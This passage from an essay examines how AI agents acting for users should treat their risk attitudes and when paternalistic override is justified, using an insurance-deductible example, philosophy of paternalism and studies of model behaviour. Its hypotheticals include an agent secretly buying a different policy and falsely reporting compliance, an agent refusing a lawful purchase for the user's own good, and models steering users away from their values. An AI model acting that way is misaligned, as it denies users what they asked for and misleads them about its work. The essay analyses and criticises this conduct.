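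Philosophers have defended a fixed attitude mainly for cases where the chooser doesn't know how the person feels about risk. Buchak thinks the chooser should then apply the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts her example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat completely relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. Buchak's intuition is that we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

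Buchak argues that nobody could reasonably complain that we had been too careful, but they could complain that we had been reckless. Thoma points out that Buchak does not explain in her 2017 paper why only recklessness should give grounds for complaint. Someone with a spasm might well complain if we cautiously gave them ice and they spent the evening in pain that heat would have relieved.

Another, later argument of Buchak's treats a person's possible futures as if they were different people, so that a cautious choice resembles a distribution that favours the worst off. Thoma objects that this argument would seem to justify caution even for a patient known to like risks, and so conflicts with deferring to the patient. Buchak (2026) returned to the comparison in a conference talk and proposed a common framework that applies whether or not the chooser knows the person's attitude to risk.

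An agent that defaulted to the most cautious reasonable attitude with a new user would give up a lot of expected value. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. If utility equals money, the $200/$100 bet is then worth −100 + 300/6 = −$50. The agent would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning a prize unless the prize was more than $500. It would also value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 3.3 tokens, less than half the value that any model in the benchmark described earlier gave it when choosing for a human.

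A cautious default can also fail the people with the least to spare. Hecht argued in 2021 that a chooser may take a risk for someone if it gives that person a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. A user who has $900 and owes $1,000 in rent tomorrow may be no better off for keeping the $900 safe. But Jonker argued in 2020 that people's vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons to be cautious when we don't know their attitude to risk. Both arguments depend on what a loss would do to the person, which an agent may be able to find out even when it doesn't know her attitude to risk.

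An agent can usually learn something about a user's attitude to risk without knowing it fully, because even her rating of her own willingness to take risks is some evidence. Until it has such evidence, it could assume that her attitude is typical. Scharding proposed in 2021 that public risks are justifiable if they are acceptable to someone with the population's average attitude to risk. An agent that adopted this idea would suit most new users better than one with an extreme default, although it would take too many risks for the most cautious.

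### How people choose for others

People do not consistently follow any of these principles. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) is a meta-analysis of studies that compared the choices people made for others with those they made for themselves. Some studies found that people took more risks for others, and some found fewer. Thoma reports that the meta-analysis also found little relation between what people predict someone would choose and what they choose for that person. So people are not simply trying to choose what the other person would choose and predicting it wrongly.

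*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It also found no clear overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others, but the type of decision mattered. In medical decisions, for instance, people tend to accept less risk for others.

Thoma observes that if either the required or the deferential view is right, people regularly fail in their duties to those they choose for. Only the permissive view avoids this implication. But common practice is weak evidence of what people ought to do, and a poor model for an agent. An agent trained on choices people made for others might learn to be cautious about medicine and inconsistent in other areas, whatever its user wanted.

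### Would she mind a risk that paid off?

Thoma argues that the choice between these views depends on the nature of attitudes to risk. Suppose the patient would have picked Treatment 1, but her doctor picks Treatment 2 and she loses no years. Did the doctor still deny her something she wanted?

On Buchak's account, an attitude to risk is a way of pursuing what one values, so the patient got everything she cared about, even though she would have pursued it differently. Stefánsson and Bradley would say she didn't, because people can value the chances themselves. One of the things this patient wanted was to be safe from disaster, and the doctor exposed her to a 10% chance of it.

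If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, the usual reasons for respecting someone's values apply equally to her attitude to risk. Buchak also supports deference, but if her view is right, deference is harder to defend, because a doctor who chooses Treatment 2 is still pursuing the patient's ends in a reasonable way. Thoma's analogy is a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, a habit that a friend shopping for her has no reason to copy.

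A person's attitude to risk may matter more to her than a habit with lettuces, because caution can be part of her character or something she has decided on. Even so, a cautious person might be glad to have someone bolder act for her, just as a shy person might want an outspoken lawyer. An agent can find out by asking "How much risk should I take for you?" as well as "How much risk do you take?"

Clatterbuck and colleagues use two travellers, Pat and Matt, to show how hard it is to tell the two accounts apart. Both hate waiting at airports and missing flights, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. Pat may have a more cautious strategy for getting what they both want. Or she may mind the wait less because it makes her feel safe. In that case, an agent that booked her a later taxi would take away something she values, even if she caught the flight.

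### Deference in medicine

Doctors already accept that a patient's view of the possible outcomes should usually guide her treatment. The philosopher Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that they should also defer to her attitude to risk. Weiss Goitiandia's *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?* explains Makins's reasons. Respecting a patient's autonomy means trying to choose as she would, and her attitude to risk affects what she would choose. Deferring to that attitude is also likely to be good for her, because she has preferences about which risks she runs.

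Buchak's account poses a problem for this argument because it treats an attitude to risk as a way of deciding, not as a desire. Nobody expects a doctor to list pros and cons just because her patient would have decided that way. Makins replies that medical options are unusually concrete, and that a patient who prefers one risky option to another seems to express a desire about the options, not just a way of deciding.

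Makins also changed his principle to deal with patients who dislike their own caution. A patient might always take the safest treatment but wish she didn't, because she knows she is missing out on real benefits. She probably wouldn't want her doctor to be as cautious as she is, so Makins says doctors should follow the attitude to risk that the patient wants to have. This version also avoids the problem with Buchak's account, since wanting to be bolder is a desire even if boldness itself is not.

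The change affects which evidence an agent should use. If a user has kept her savings in cash for 20 years but tells the agent that she regrets this and wants to be braver, copying her past choices will reproduce the attitude she rejects. Her written instructions could be a better guide, even though Ellis and Huang found that such instructions predicted people's later choices slightly less well than earlier choices did.

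*On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, one of several replies to Makins in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, discusses how hard it is to identify the risk attitudes that patients endorse. Many patients have never thought about whether they approve of their own caution, and a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient. It is also unclear why the doctor should stop at the attitudes a patient endorses, since the patient might have doubts about endorsing them. And if only attitudes the patient has reflected on count as her own, the principle gives doctors more room to set aside what she says, which is the opposite of what Makins intended.

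*Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk* (2023) adds that the approach is ethically risky in mental health care, and that deferring to a patient's risk attitude can discourage a doctor from exploring what the patient wants. An agent that labels its user "cautious" and never asks again would have the same fault. *What about the reasonableness of patients’ risk attitudes?* (2023) challenges Makins on whether a patient's attitude must also be reasonable.

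According to *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023), the practical question is which treatments a doctor should offer. British doctors must involve patients in decisions and obtain their consent, so they cannot give Treatment 2 to someone who prefers Treatment 1. But a doctor who never mentions Treatment 2 has effectively made the choice for the patient. An agent that asks for approval before it books anything can do the same by leaving every tight connection off its list of flights, so that the user never gets the chance to take that risk.

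In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) responds to two common themes in these replies, whether his view defers to patients too much or too little and how doctors could learn enough about patients to apply it. The second problem may be easier for an agent that works for the same person for years than for a doctor who sees her for ten minutes.

### A representative or a tool?

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and the user judges the tool by its results.

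Deference to the user's attitude to risk is most plausible when the agent represents her to others. Suppose it writes emails and arranges meetings in her name, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. If she is careful and it makes reckless promises, it misrepresents her to the people it writes to. She may also reasonably deny responsibility for promises she would never have made.

Their model for the off-the-shelf tool is a menu of investment funds. A guide from the broker Charles Schwab compares portfolios that experts have put together:

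| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Hypothetical value of $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

The customer chooses how much risk to take, but only from three portfolios that the experts consider sensible, none of which holds only stocks or only bonds. An agent could offer a similar menu and show how each setting has performed. This gives the user less control than a proxy agent would, but it lets her see what she may give up by being cautious. In this comparison, the conservative portfolio ended up worth less than half as much as the aggressive one.

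Even a representative can't always copy the user's attitude to risk, because the user may be cautious about two things that conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who dislikes short-term losses and also worries about having enough money at retirement. Safe deposits avoid short-term losses but may leave her short of money when she retires. An adviser who wanted to defer to her would still have to decide which concern to put first, or ask her.

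Human professionals also have some discretion. An adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but can refuse to help. No developer should build a car that copies its owner's habit of driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, since other people would bear much of the risk.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an agent's basic task is to match its user's preferences. They argue that it should meet standards for its role that the people affected negotiate and agree on. In a narrow task such as travel planning, people usually know how they would trade time against comfort, so the agent can learn to score the options and choose the highest. It should not assume that the same scoring applies to other tasks.

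Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, the assistant helps the person make an informed decision without declaring which is best. It also respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. For the two treatments, such an assistant would explain that with Treatment 1 she would lose 0.2 more years on average but could not lose 18, and would leave the choice to her.

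This ideal is less helpful when the agent has to act without asking. A good assistant may have to accept or refuse a fare within seconds, and the paper doesn't specify how cautious the assistant should be. But roles in which people already act for others have more specific standards, some of them set by law.

### What the law expects of human proxies

When a patient can no longer decide for herself, courts and doctors in many American states ask her representative to make the decision she would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. This standard is close to the deferential view. If the patient was always cautious, her representative should pick Treatment 1, even if he would take Treatment 2 himself. If nobody knows what she would have chosen, the representative usually has to decide what is best for her.

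In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a best-interests standard, which is closer to substituted judgment than its name suggests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Her lifelong caution would therefore count in favour of Treatment 1, but it would be one consideration among several, and the decision-maker would not have to choose as she would have.

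The Act applies the best-interests standard only to people who lack the mental capacity to make the decision in question. A person has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate her decision. Under the Act, nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Refusing the $200/$100 bet, or choosing A and D in Allais's problem, therefore does not show that a person needs others to decide for her. Most people who use an AI agent have capacity, so the standard does not support a developer that wants to replace their judgement with its own view of their interests.

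A user who delegates her investments is more like the client of a financial firm. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm that gives personal investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must check that its choices are suitable for her. It must ask about her knowledge and experience, her financial situation and her objectives, including how much risk she is willing to take, and consider how much she can afford to lose. A firm that gives advice through software has the same duties.

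Suitability rules therefore defer to the client's attitude to risk, but only within the losses she can bear. If she is cautious, the firm can't recommend a risky fund just because its average return is higher. If she is willing to take the risk but would lose her home in a crash, her willingness doesn't make the fund suitable. She can usually still buy it through a broker that gives no advice, so the limit applies only to what the firm recommends or does for her.

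The rules also differ from Buchak's view on what to do when information is missing. If the firm can't get the information it needs, it is not allowed to recommend anything, however safe. An investment agent could follow the same rule by refusing to trade until it has asked a few questions. That wouldn't work for an agent in an emergency, or for one whose user will lose a cheap fare if it waits, because doing nothing is also risky.

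### One user's caution and a million users' money

Human proxies usually act for one person or a limited number of clients, but a developer can determine how much risk an agent takes for everyone who uses it. It is therefore often unclear whether an AI agent acts for its individual user or for someone who controls many such agents, such as a developer or a regulator. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

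In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre has to send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person, and at the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

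The developer's decision looks different because it settles what the centre will do in every emergency. Over 100 separate such emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is as small as the chance of losing money on Samuelson's 100 bets. Thoma argues that, from this perspective, caution in each emergency is unreasonable.

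If the gamble's advantage is small, it takes many more repetitions before the gamble is likely to do better. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 emergencies, that gamble would do worse than the certain rescue about 46% of the time, and that figure would fall to 1% only after roughly 27,000 emergencies. No rescue centre will face that many, but a developer whose agents book flights or trade shares could face that many choices.

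Users would sometimes all agree to a common setting because each gains from it, as when self-driving cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams. But in the rescue example and in most bets, a cautious user gains nothing when other people's agents take risks, so she has no reason of her own to accept the developer's setting.

The total also matters more in the rescue example than in choices whose results fall only on the user. If 10,000 patients have Treatment 2, they will almost certainly lose fewer years in total than if they all have Treatment 1, about 18,000 rather than 20,000. But about 1,000 of them will lose 18 years each, and those patients don't benefit from the years the others keep.

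Mogensen gives an example in which total welfare is certain. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would raise one of them to 11 and reduce the other to 0, so total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. If both have the risk function r(p) = p², each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. A developer who cared only about total welfare would toss the coin, while one who deferred to the two people would not.

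Thoma sees problems with both approaches. If developers let every user's agent be cautious, the combined results will almost certainly be worse, and it seems unfair to blame the developers for that. If they make every agent risk neutral, they impose their own attitude to risk where people used to decide for themselves, and it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a gamble she would have refused. Thoma therefore doubts the popular view that developers and users can simply share responsibility for what an agent does.

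Thoma thinks that if agents represent individuals, developers should let users set how much risk their agents take. The case for this is strongest when a user bears the results herself, as with her savings or flights. It is weaker for cars and rescue centres, where the risks fall on other people who had no say in the setting.

A user's risk setting should still account for repeated bets in her own life, since she may, like Samuelson's colleague, accept 100 bets together that she would refuse one at a time. A developer can't reassure her in the same way by citing 100 other users who each take one bet.

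The developer also can't always rely on the total across users, because Thoma's calculations, like those for Samuelson's bets, assume independent outcomes. If a million agents buy the same fund because they all run on the same risk-neutral model, a crash will hit all their users at once.

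## When may an agent override what the person asked for?

Even if developers let users set how much risk their agents take, a user may give an instruction that looks like a bad deal. Suppose a user asks her agent to renew her home insurance with a $500 deductible, the part of each claim she pays herself. A policy with a $1,000 deductible would cost $100 less a year. She has a 5% chance of making a claim in any year, so the lower deductible saves her 0.05 × $500 = $25 a year on average. The agent explains this to her, but she insists on the $500 deductible.

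Many homeowners choose as she does. In a 2010 study of 50,000 home insurance policies, the economist Justin Sydnor found that most customers had chosen a deductible below $1,000. Those with a $500 deductible typically paid about $100 a year extra for it, although fewer than one in twenty made a claim each year.

### What each policy would do with her instruction

With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory mostly predicts that she would turn down the lower deductible, even though loss aversion looks like the obvious explanation for choosing it. The theory gives a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11%, so avoiding an extra $500 loss adds 2.25 × 0.1114 × 500^0.88 = 59.5 to the lower deductible's value. If she also counts the premium as a loss, it subtracts 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 129.5.

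But she may not feel the premium as a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a payment that someone fully expected to make doesn't count as a loss. The premium then costs her only 57.5, and the prediction depends on how she thinks about the claim.

| How she sees the choice | Benefit of the lower deductible | Cost of the premium | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premium is a loss, and the extra $500 is another | 59.5 | 129.5 | Refuses |
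| The premium is ordinary spending, and the extra $500 is a separate loss | 59.5 | 57.5 | Accepts, narrowly |
| The premium is ordinary spending, and she compares losing $1,000 with losing $500 | 50.0 | 57.5 | Refuses |

An agent that tried to copy her choices using published parameters could therefore refuse the cover she asked for. The next table shows how each of the five candidate policies would handle her instruction.

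| Policy | Reasoning | Deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Impose expected utility | With logarithmic utility and $50,000 of wealth, the lower deductible is worth about $25 a year | $1,000 |
| Copy the user | Her own choice is the best evidence of what she would do | $500 |
| Correct, then maximise | The lower deductible is worth about $14 with the 1992 value curve for losses, or about $25 with a single curve over total wealth | $1,000 |
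| Fit the closest model | Depends on her other choices | Either |
| Ask | She has heard the arithmetic and insists | $500 |

A sufficiently cautious utility function can explain her instruction, so the instruction alone does not violate the axioms. But an exponential function barely cautious enough to justify the purchase would also make the agent refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $340 and winning any amount, however large. For someone with $50,000, that is a relative risk aversion of about 100, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. Sydnor found similarly implausible levels of caution. If she also owns shares or takes other moderate risks, an agent using the model that best fits all her choices will probably decline the purchase.

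The agent would save her an average of $75 a year by overruling her, which grows to about $6,800 over 35 years at 5% interest. Whether that entitles the agent to overrule her is a question about paternalism, which means acting against a person's wishes for her own good.

### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may force a person to do something in order to protect others, but never just because it would be better for him. In one of his examples, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

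Mill applied a different rule when the bridge is dangerous but may well hold. In that case, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or distracted to think. Choosing a deductible also means choosing which risks to run, so under Mill's rule the agent would warn the user and then buy what she asked for.

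The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism, which Arneson (2005) examines in detail in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough, for instance because of coercion, a factual mistake, bad reasoning or panic. Hard paternalism also protects competent adults from fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may also step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

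Suppose the user thinks that a quarter of homeowners make a claim each year. If she were right, the lower deductible would save her $125 a year on average, and her instruction would make sense. A soft paternalist would want the agent to discover her mistake and correct it. If she knows that the figure is 5% and still wants the lower deductible, only a hard paternalist could justify overruling her.

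Because Feinberg counts bad reasoning as a ground for interference, his view could justify far more interference than he intended. If every violation of the axioms is a reasoning error, an agent could call itself a soft paternalist while replacing any choice that didn't fit expected utility theory. But in the experiments described earlier, many people kept such choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. An agent needs better evidence of an error than the violation itself, such as a wrong belief about how often people file claims.

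Arneson defends hard paternalism against Feinberg. He argues that no right is absolute, because the same right can protect something trivial in one case and something vital in another. The right not to be robbed protects even a spare shirt button, and the right against paternalism applies both to a seat-belt law and to a government that dictates its citizens' whole way of life. Arneson thinks a slight interference that would prevent a disaster can be justified even against a voluntary choice. His argument gives an agent little reason to overrule someone when $75 a year is at stake.

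### Means, ends and four reasons to defer

Another distinction is whether the person has chosen the wrong means or the wrong ends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin calls a paternalist "weak" if she interferes only with the means people choose to reach their ends, and "strong" if she also interferes with the ends themselves. A weak paternalist would make a motorist wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he would rather feel the wind in his hair.

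Weak paternalism, which Thoma calls means paternalism, overrides a person's choice of means but not her ends. The insurance case shows how hard it can be to keep to that limit. The $500 deductible is a poor choice if the user wants as much money as possible in the long run, but the right one if she wants never to face a repair bill above $500. Her purchase is consistent with either goal, so an agent that assumed the first could override her ends without knowing it.

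Thoma identifies four common reasons for deferring to people about their own good. Some theorists think a person's wellbeing consists in getting what she prefers. Others think she usually knows better than an outsider what is good for her. A third reason is the liberal principle that the state and other authorities should stay neutral between ideas of a good life. Finally, overriding someone's judgement for her own good may wrong her even if she benefits, because it is insulting or because the decision was hers to make.

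These reasons are weaker when the agent and the user disagree only about how to achieve what she wants. An agent with access to an insurer's records may know far more about claims than the user could, so it has less reason to assume that she knows best on that subject. The objection that the decision is hers would still apply even if the agent's forecasts were perfect.

### Is the agent interfering, or just failing at its task?

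According to Dworkin, one person acts paternalistically towards another if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes that doing so will benefit her or promote her interests or values. These three conditions distinguish several ways an agent's user could end up with a $1,000 deductible after asking for $500.

If the agent misread her message, it failed at its task but did not act paternalistically, since the mistake had nothing to do with her good. If it chose the policy that pays its developer a higher commission, it betrayed her trust, but that was not paternalism either. If she had told it to buy whatever cover made sense, she would have agreed to let it choose the $1,000 deductible.

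Suppose instead that the agent tells her it won't buy the lower deductible because it would waste her money, and gives her a link to buy it herself. It is unclear whether this meets Dworkin's condition of interference. He discusses a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves her share to a sibling to spend in her interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin doubts that her father interfered with her liberty or autonomy.

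Thoma would still count the refusal as paternalistic. On her view, a government that hands out goods instead of money can be paternalistic, even though it gives people more than they had before, because it doesn't respect their judgement about what they need. If the agent refuses openly, the user can still buy the policy elsewhere, but the refusal restricts the user more when it is harder to do without the agent.

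The clearest case of interference is an agent that buys the $1,000 deductible when the person asked for a lower one, then tells her it followed her instructions. Dworkin observes that a lie can make an option harder to take while hiding that difficulty from the person. She has no reason to buy the lower deductible elsewhere if she believes she already has it, and she may find out only when she makes a claim.

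A mistake and a secret override can have the same result for her. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers both by defining a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions, including those taken on her behalf, don't match her values. Once she notices the problem, she can usually correct a misunderstanding by repeating her instruction, but that won't help if the agent has already decided that she is wrong.

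### Steering her by her own lights

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler form of paternalism in 2003. They wanted governments and companies to "nudge" people, which means changing how options are presented to influence choices, without banning any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them leave, instead of waiting for them to join. The aim is to make people better off by their own judgment.

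They also argue that some influence is unavoidable, because every way of arranging options makes some choices more likely. An agent can't avoid it either, because it has to show one deductible first and has to buy something if the user doesn't reply. Whether it puts the $1,000 deductible or the $500 one first, it nudges the user.

Critics object that some nudges work only because people reason badly or don't notice them. Dworkin's examples range from a warning label, whose purpose is obvious, to a picture of eyes that an office hung above its coffee machine to get workers to pay. He suggests that a hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if learning about it would lead her to reject its influence, so that it stopped working. The agent could avoid this problem by stating that it had put the cheaper option first because people tend to keep whatever they see first. In a study of end-of-life care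 that Dworkin cites, telling people about a default did not weaken its effect.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes several situations in which people might use the standard in the paper's title. Some people know what they want and need help finding it, as a driver needs directions. Some have a self-control problem and want help with it. In other cases the nudge itself shapes what people want, so they may be content with more than one result, and the standard doesn't tell the planner which to choose.

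One of his examples of the last kind, quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018), is about insurance. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with a high deductible, and she prefers it. Had she been enrolled in an expensive plan with a low deductible, she would have preferred that one. An agent that set up Mary's insurance could point to her satisfaction as proof that it had chosen well, whichever plan it picked.

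The economist Robert Sugden replied that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. On the first reading, a person's judgement is what she actually thinks, as when a smoker says he wants to quit. On the second, it is what she would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. The user who insists on a $500 deductible does not think she is making a mistake, so on the first reading there is nothing to correct. The second reading assumes a hidden rational self, which Sugden and his colleagues doubt exists. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls Sugden's critique powerful.

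Sugden's own standard is opportunity. In his view, a person benefits from having more options that she might want and can afford, whether or not her wants are consistent. An agent that followed him would find the best price for each deductible and let her pick. This suits a user who is choosing for herself, but it is less helpful to one who uses an agent to avoid choosing. It also provides little protection against the dealer in the money pump, who only adds to people's options.

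Sunstein (2026) extends his approach to AI in *Liberal AI*, arguing that AI "choice engines" could help consumers overcome missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose. He warns that self-interested companies could use the same systems to exploit or manipulate people, and calls for legal safeguards. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly because the chooser knows best, and that defence weakens if a machine can identify her biases and predict her future wants better than she can. A defence of her freedom would then have to rely more on the idea that some decisions are simply hers to make.

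### A welfare test that relies on her choices

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for someone without assuming that she has hidden, consistent preferences. They separate the options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the order of a list or the wording of a question. Under their test, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

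Suppose the user picks the $500 deductible whichever option comes first, and whether she sees the premium as $100 a year or $8.33 a month. The test then ranks the $500 deductible above the higher one for her, even though it costs four times what it saves on average. The test can't rank the plans for Mary, because she picks each of them under some conditions. An agent that applied the test would have to leave Mary's decision open or settle it on other grounds.

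Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to disregard some choices, mainly when there is evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. If the user had believed that claims were five times as common as they are, her earlier purchases would be weak evidence of what is good for her. But if the agent treats every departure from expected utility as a misunderstanding, it will correct her choices in much the same way as the prospect-theory correction that Thoma rejects.

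### What people impose on others

In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), some participants decided which combinations of earlier and later payments others could choose from. The participants who set the options often removed the impatient ones, which paid less but sooner. They could have given advice instead, and they believed that the restrictions helped.

Participants removed the impatient options even when every payment was in the future, so their choices couldn't be explained by the temptation of immediate money, which is a common argument for such restrictions. They acted as if they wanted others to live up to the participants' own ideals, and didn't mainly remove options that they wished they could resist themselves. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

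The experiment was about patience, not risk, so it doesn't show how people would treat someone who wants a low deductible. But the raters whose judgements shape a model may behave the same way. A rater who prides himself on never buying unnecessary insurance may mark down an agent for buying it, and sincerely believe he is protecting the user.

### Explaining the conflict, asking and then complying

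An agent can avoid most of these problems by explaining the conflict, asking the user what she wants and then doing it. For the deductible, a useful explanation would cover more than one year. Over ten years, she would pay $1,000 extra for the lower deductible. If she can make at most one claim a year, she has a 60% chance of making none and a 32% chance of making one, and in both cases the higher deductible would save her money. With two claims, both options would cost the same. The lower deductible would save her money only if she made three or more claims, which has a probability of about 1%.

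Her answer may reveal a mistake, a practical problem or an aim that the agent hadn't considered. If she didn't know that claims were so rare, she may change her mind. If she couldn't find $1,000 at short notice, the agent could suggest putting the $100 aside each year, but she wouldn't have saved enough if the roof leaked next month. If she replies that she sleeps better knowing that no claim will cost her more than $500, the agent has learned why she wants the policy and should buy it.

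How an agent explains its advice also matters. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers for a series of everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured but justified it with a competing value, another appeal​ed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision, and the third matched on both. Participants chose to ask the adviser that shared only their values 40% of the time, the one that shared only their decision about 30% of the time, and the one that matched on both 32% of the time. A user may therefore be more willing to consider an unwelcome recommendation if the agent starts from what she cares about, such as avoiding a bill she can't pay.

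The same participants were less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one, so agreeing with a person's values evidently does not give an agent permission to act for her. In hypothetical new tasks, they chose none of the three advisers 12% of the time when they only had to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Models do not reliably ask questions or accept the answers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on messages from simulated users, with another model scoring the replies. When a message left out crucial information, the models scored an average of 24% for asking about it. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%.

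A second set of messages was closer to the insurance case. The simulated users had odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to choose between acting on them and gaining something conventional, such as money. Models scored well if they accepted the value and helped, and badly if they steered the person towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42%. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25%, although they were the best at leaving important life decisions to the user (60%, compared with 18% for xAI's). A model can therefore be good at leaving decisions to the user and still push for a particular answer.

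These results come from single messages that a model wrote, and developers have since released newer systems. The scoring also depends on a debatable view of what supports a person's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick answer based on a guess over a question that slows them down.

### When asking costs too much or leads her on

Some people use an agent because they don't want to make decisions. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, argues that an institution overrides people's wishes too if it makes them choose when they would rather not. An agent that asked about every small purchase would impose its own idea of how involved the user should be.

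The agent should probably ask her once about the deductible, because even a one-in-three chance that the explanation changes her mind is worth $25 a year on average. For smaller sums, she could set a threshold, for instance by telling the agent not to ask about any choice that costs her less than $50 a year.

Asking too many questions can also make her approval meaningless, because she may tap "approve" without considering each decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that human oversight can become a rubber stamp when people must approve many decisions quickly and the machine supplies both the options and the recommendation. They argue that meaningful oversight depends on whether the person has the time, information and motivation to disagree.

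The wording of the question can influence her answer. She may say no to "Do you want to pay $100 for something worth $25?" but yes to "Would you like to cap your repair bills for $8 a month?", though both describe the same policy. The agent could give her the yearly cost, the chance of a claim and the most she could have to pay under each option, and leave out words such as "waste" and "protect". It should also stop asking once she has answered. If it raises the subject at every renewal until she gives in, it has overridden her. Sunstein makes a similar point in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* about nudges, which people may have good reasons to reject.

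Developers also can't rely on users to object when an agent takes over too much. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for replies that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by writing all of someone's messages to a romantic partner. The most common severe type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written and felt that the words weren't theirs. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the study mostly measured potential harm rather than actual harm. Even so, an agent that learned from immediate approval could learn to make decisions for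 people who would later wish it hadn't.

### Large stakes, no time and harm to others

Feinberg thought the more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. The user can change her deductible next year, so one clear confirmation is enough. If she tells the agent to put all $40,000 of her savings into one company's shares, the agent has reason to check more carefully. It could ask whether someone has pressured her, show her what a bad year would do to her plans, and wait a day before buying.

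Such a delay is a small interference, and it may cost her money if the price rises. Soft paternalism supports the delay as a way to find out whether she means what she asked, and Arneson's argument supports it because the interference is slight and the possible loss is large. If she still wants the shares the next day, the agent can buy them or openly refuse, so it has no need to buy something else in secret.

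Sometimes the agent can't ask. Suppose the user told it to renew her home insurance with a $500 deductible, but she is on a flight when the policy comes up for renewal, and an error on the insurer's website has raised the extra premium for that deductible from $100 to $10,000. The agent can be almost certain that she wouldn't want to pay that. This is like Mill's unsafe bridge when there is no time for a warning. The agent could take the $1,000 deductible for now, so that the house stays insured, and tell her as soon as she lands. Unlike in the original case, it would be departing from her words to do what she obviously meant.

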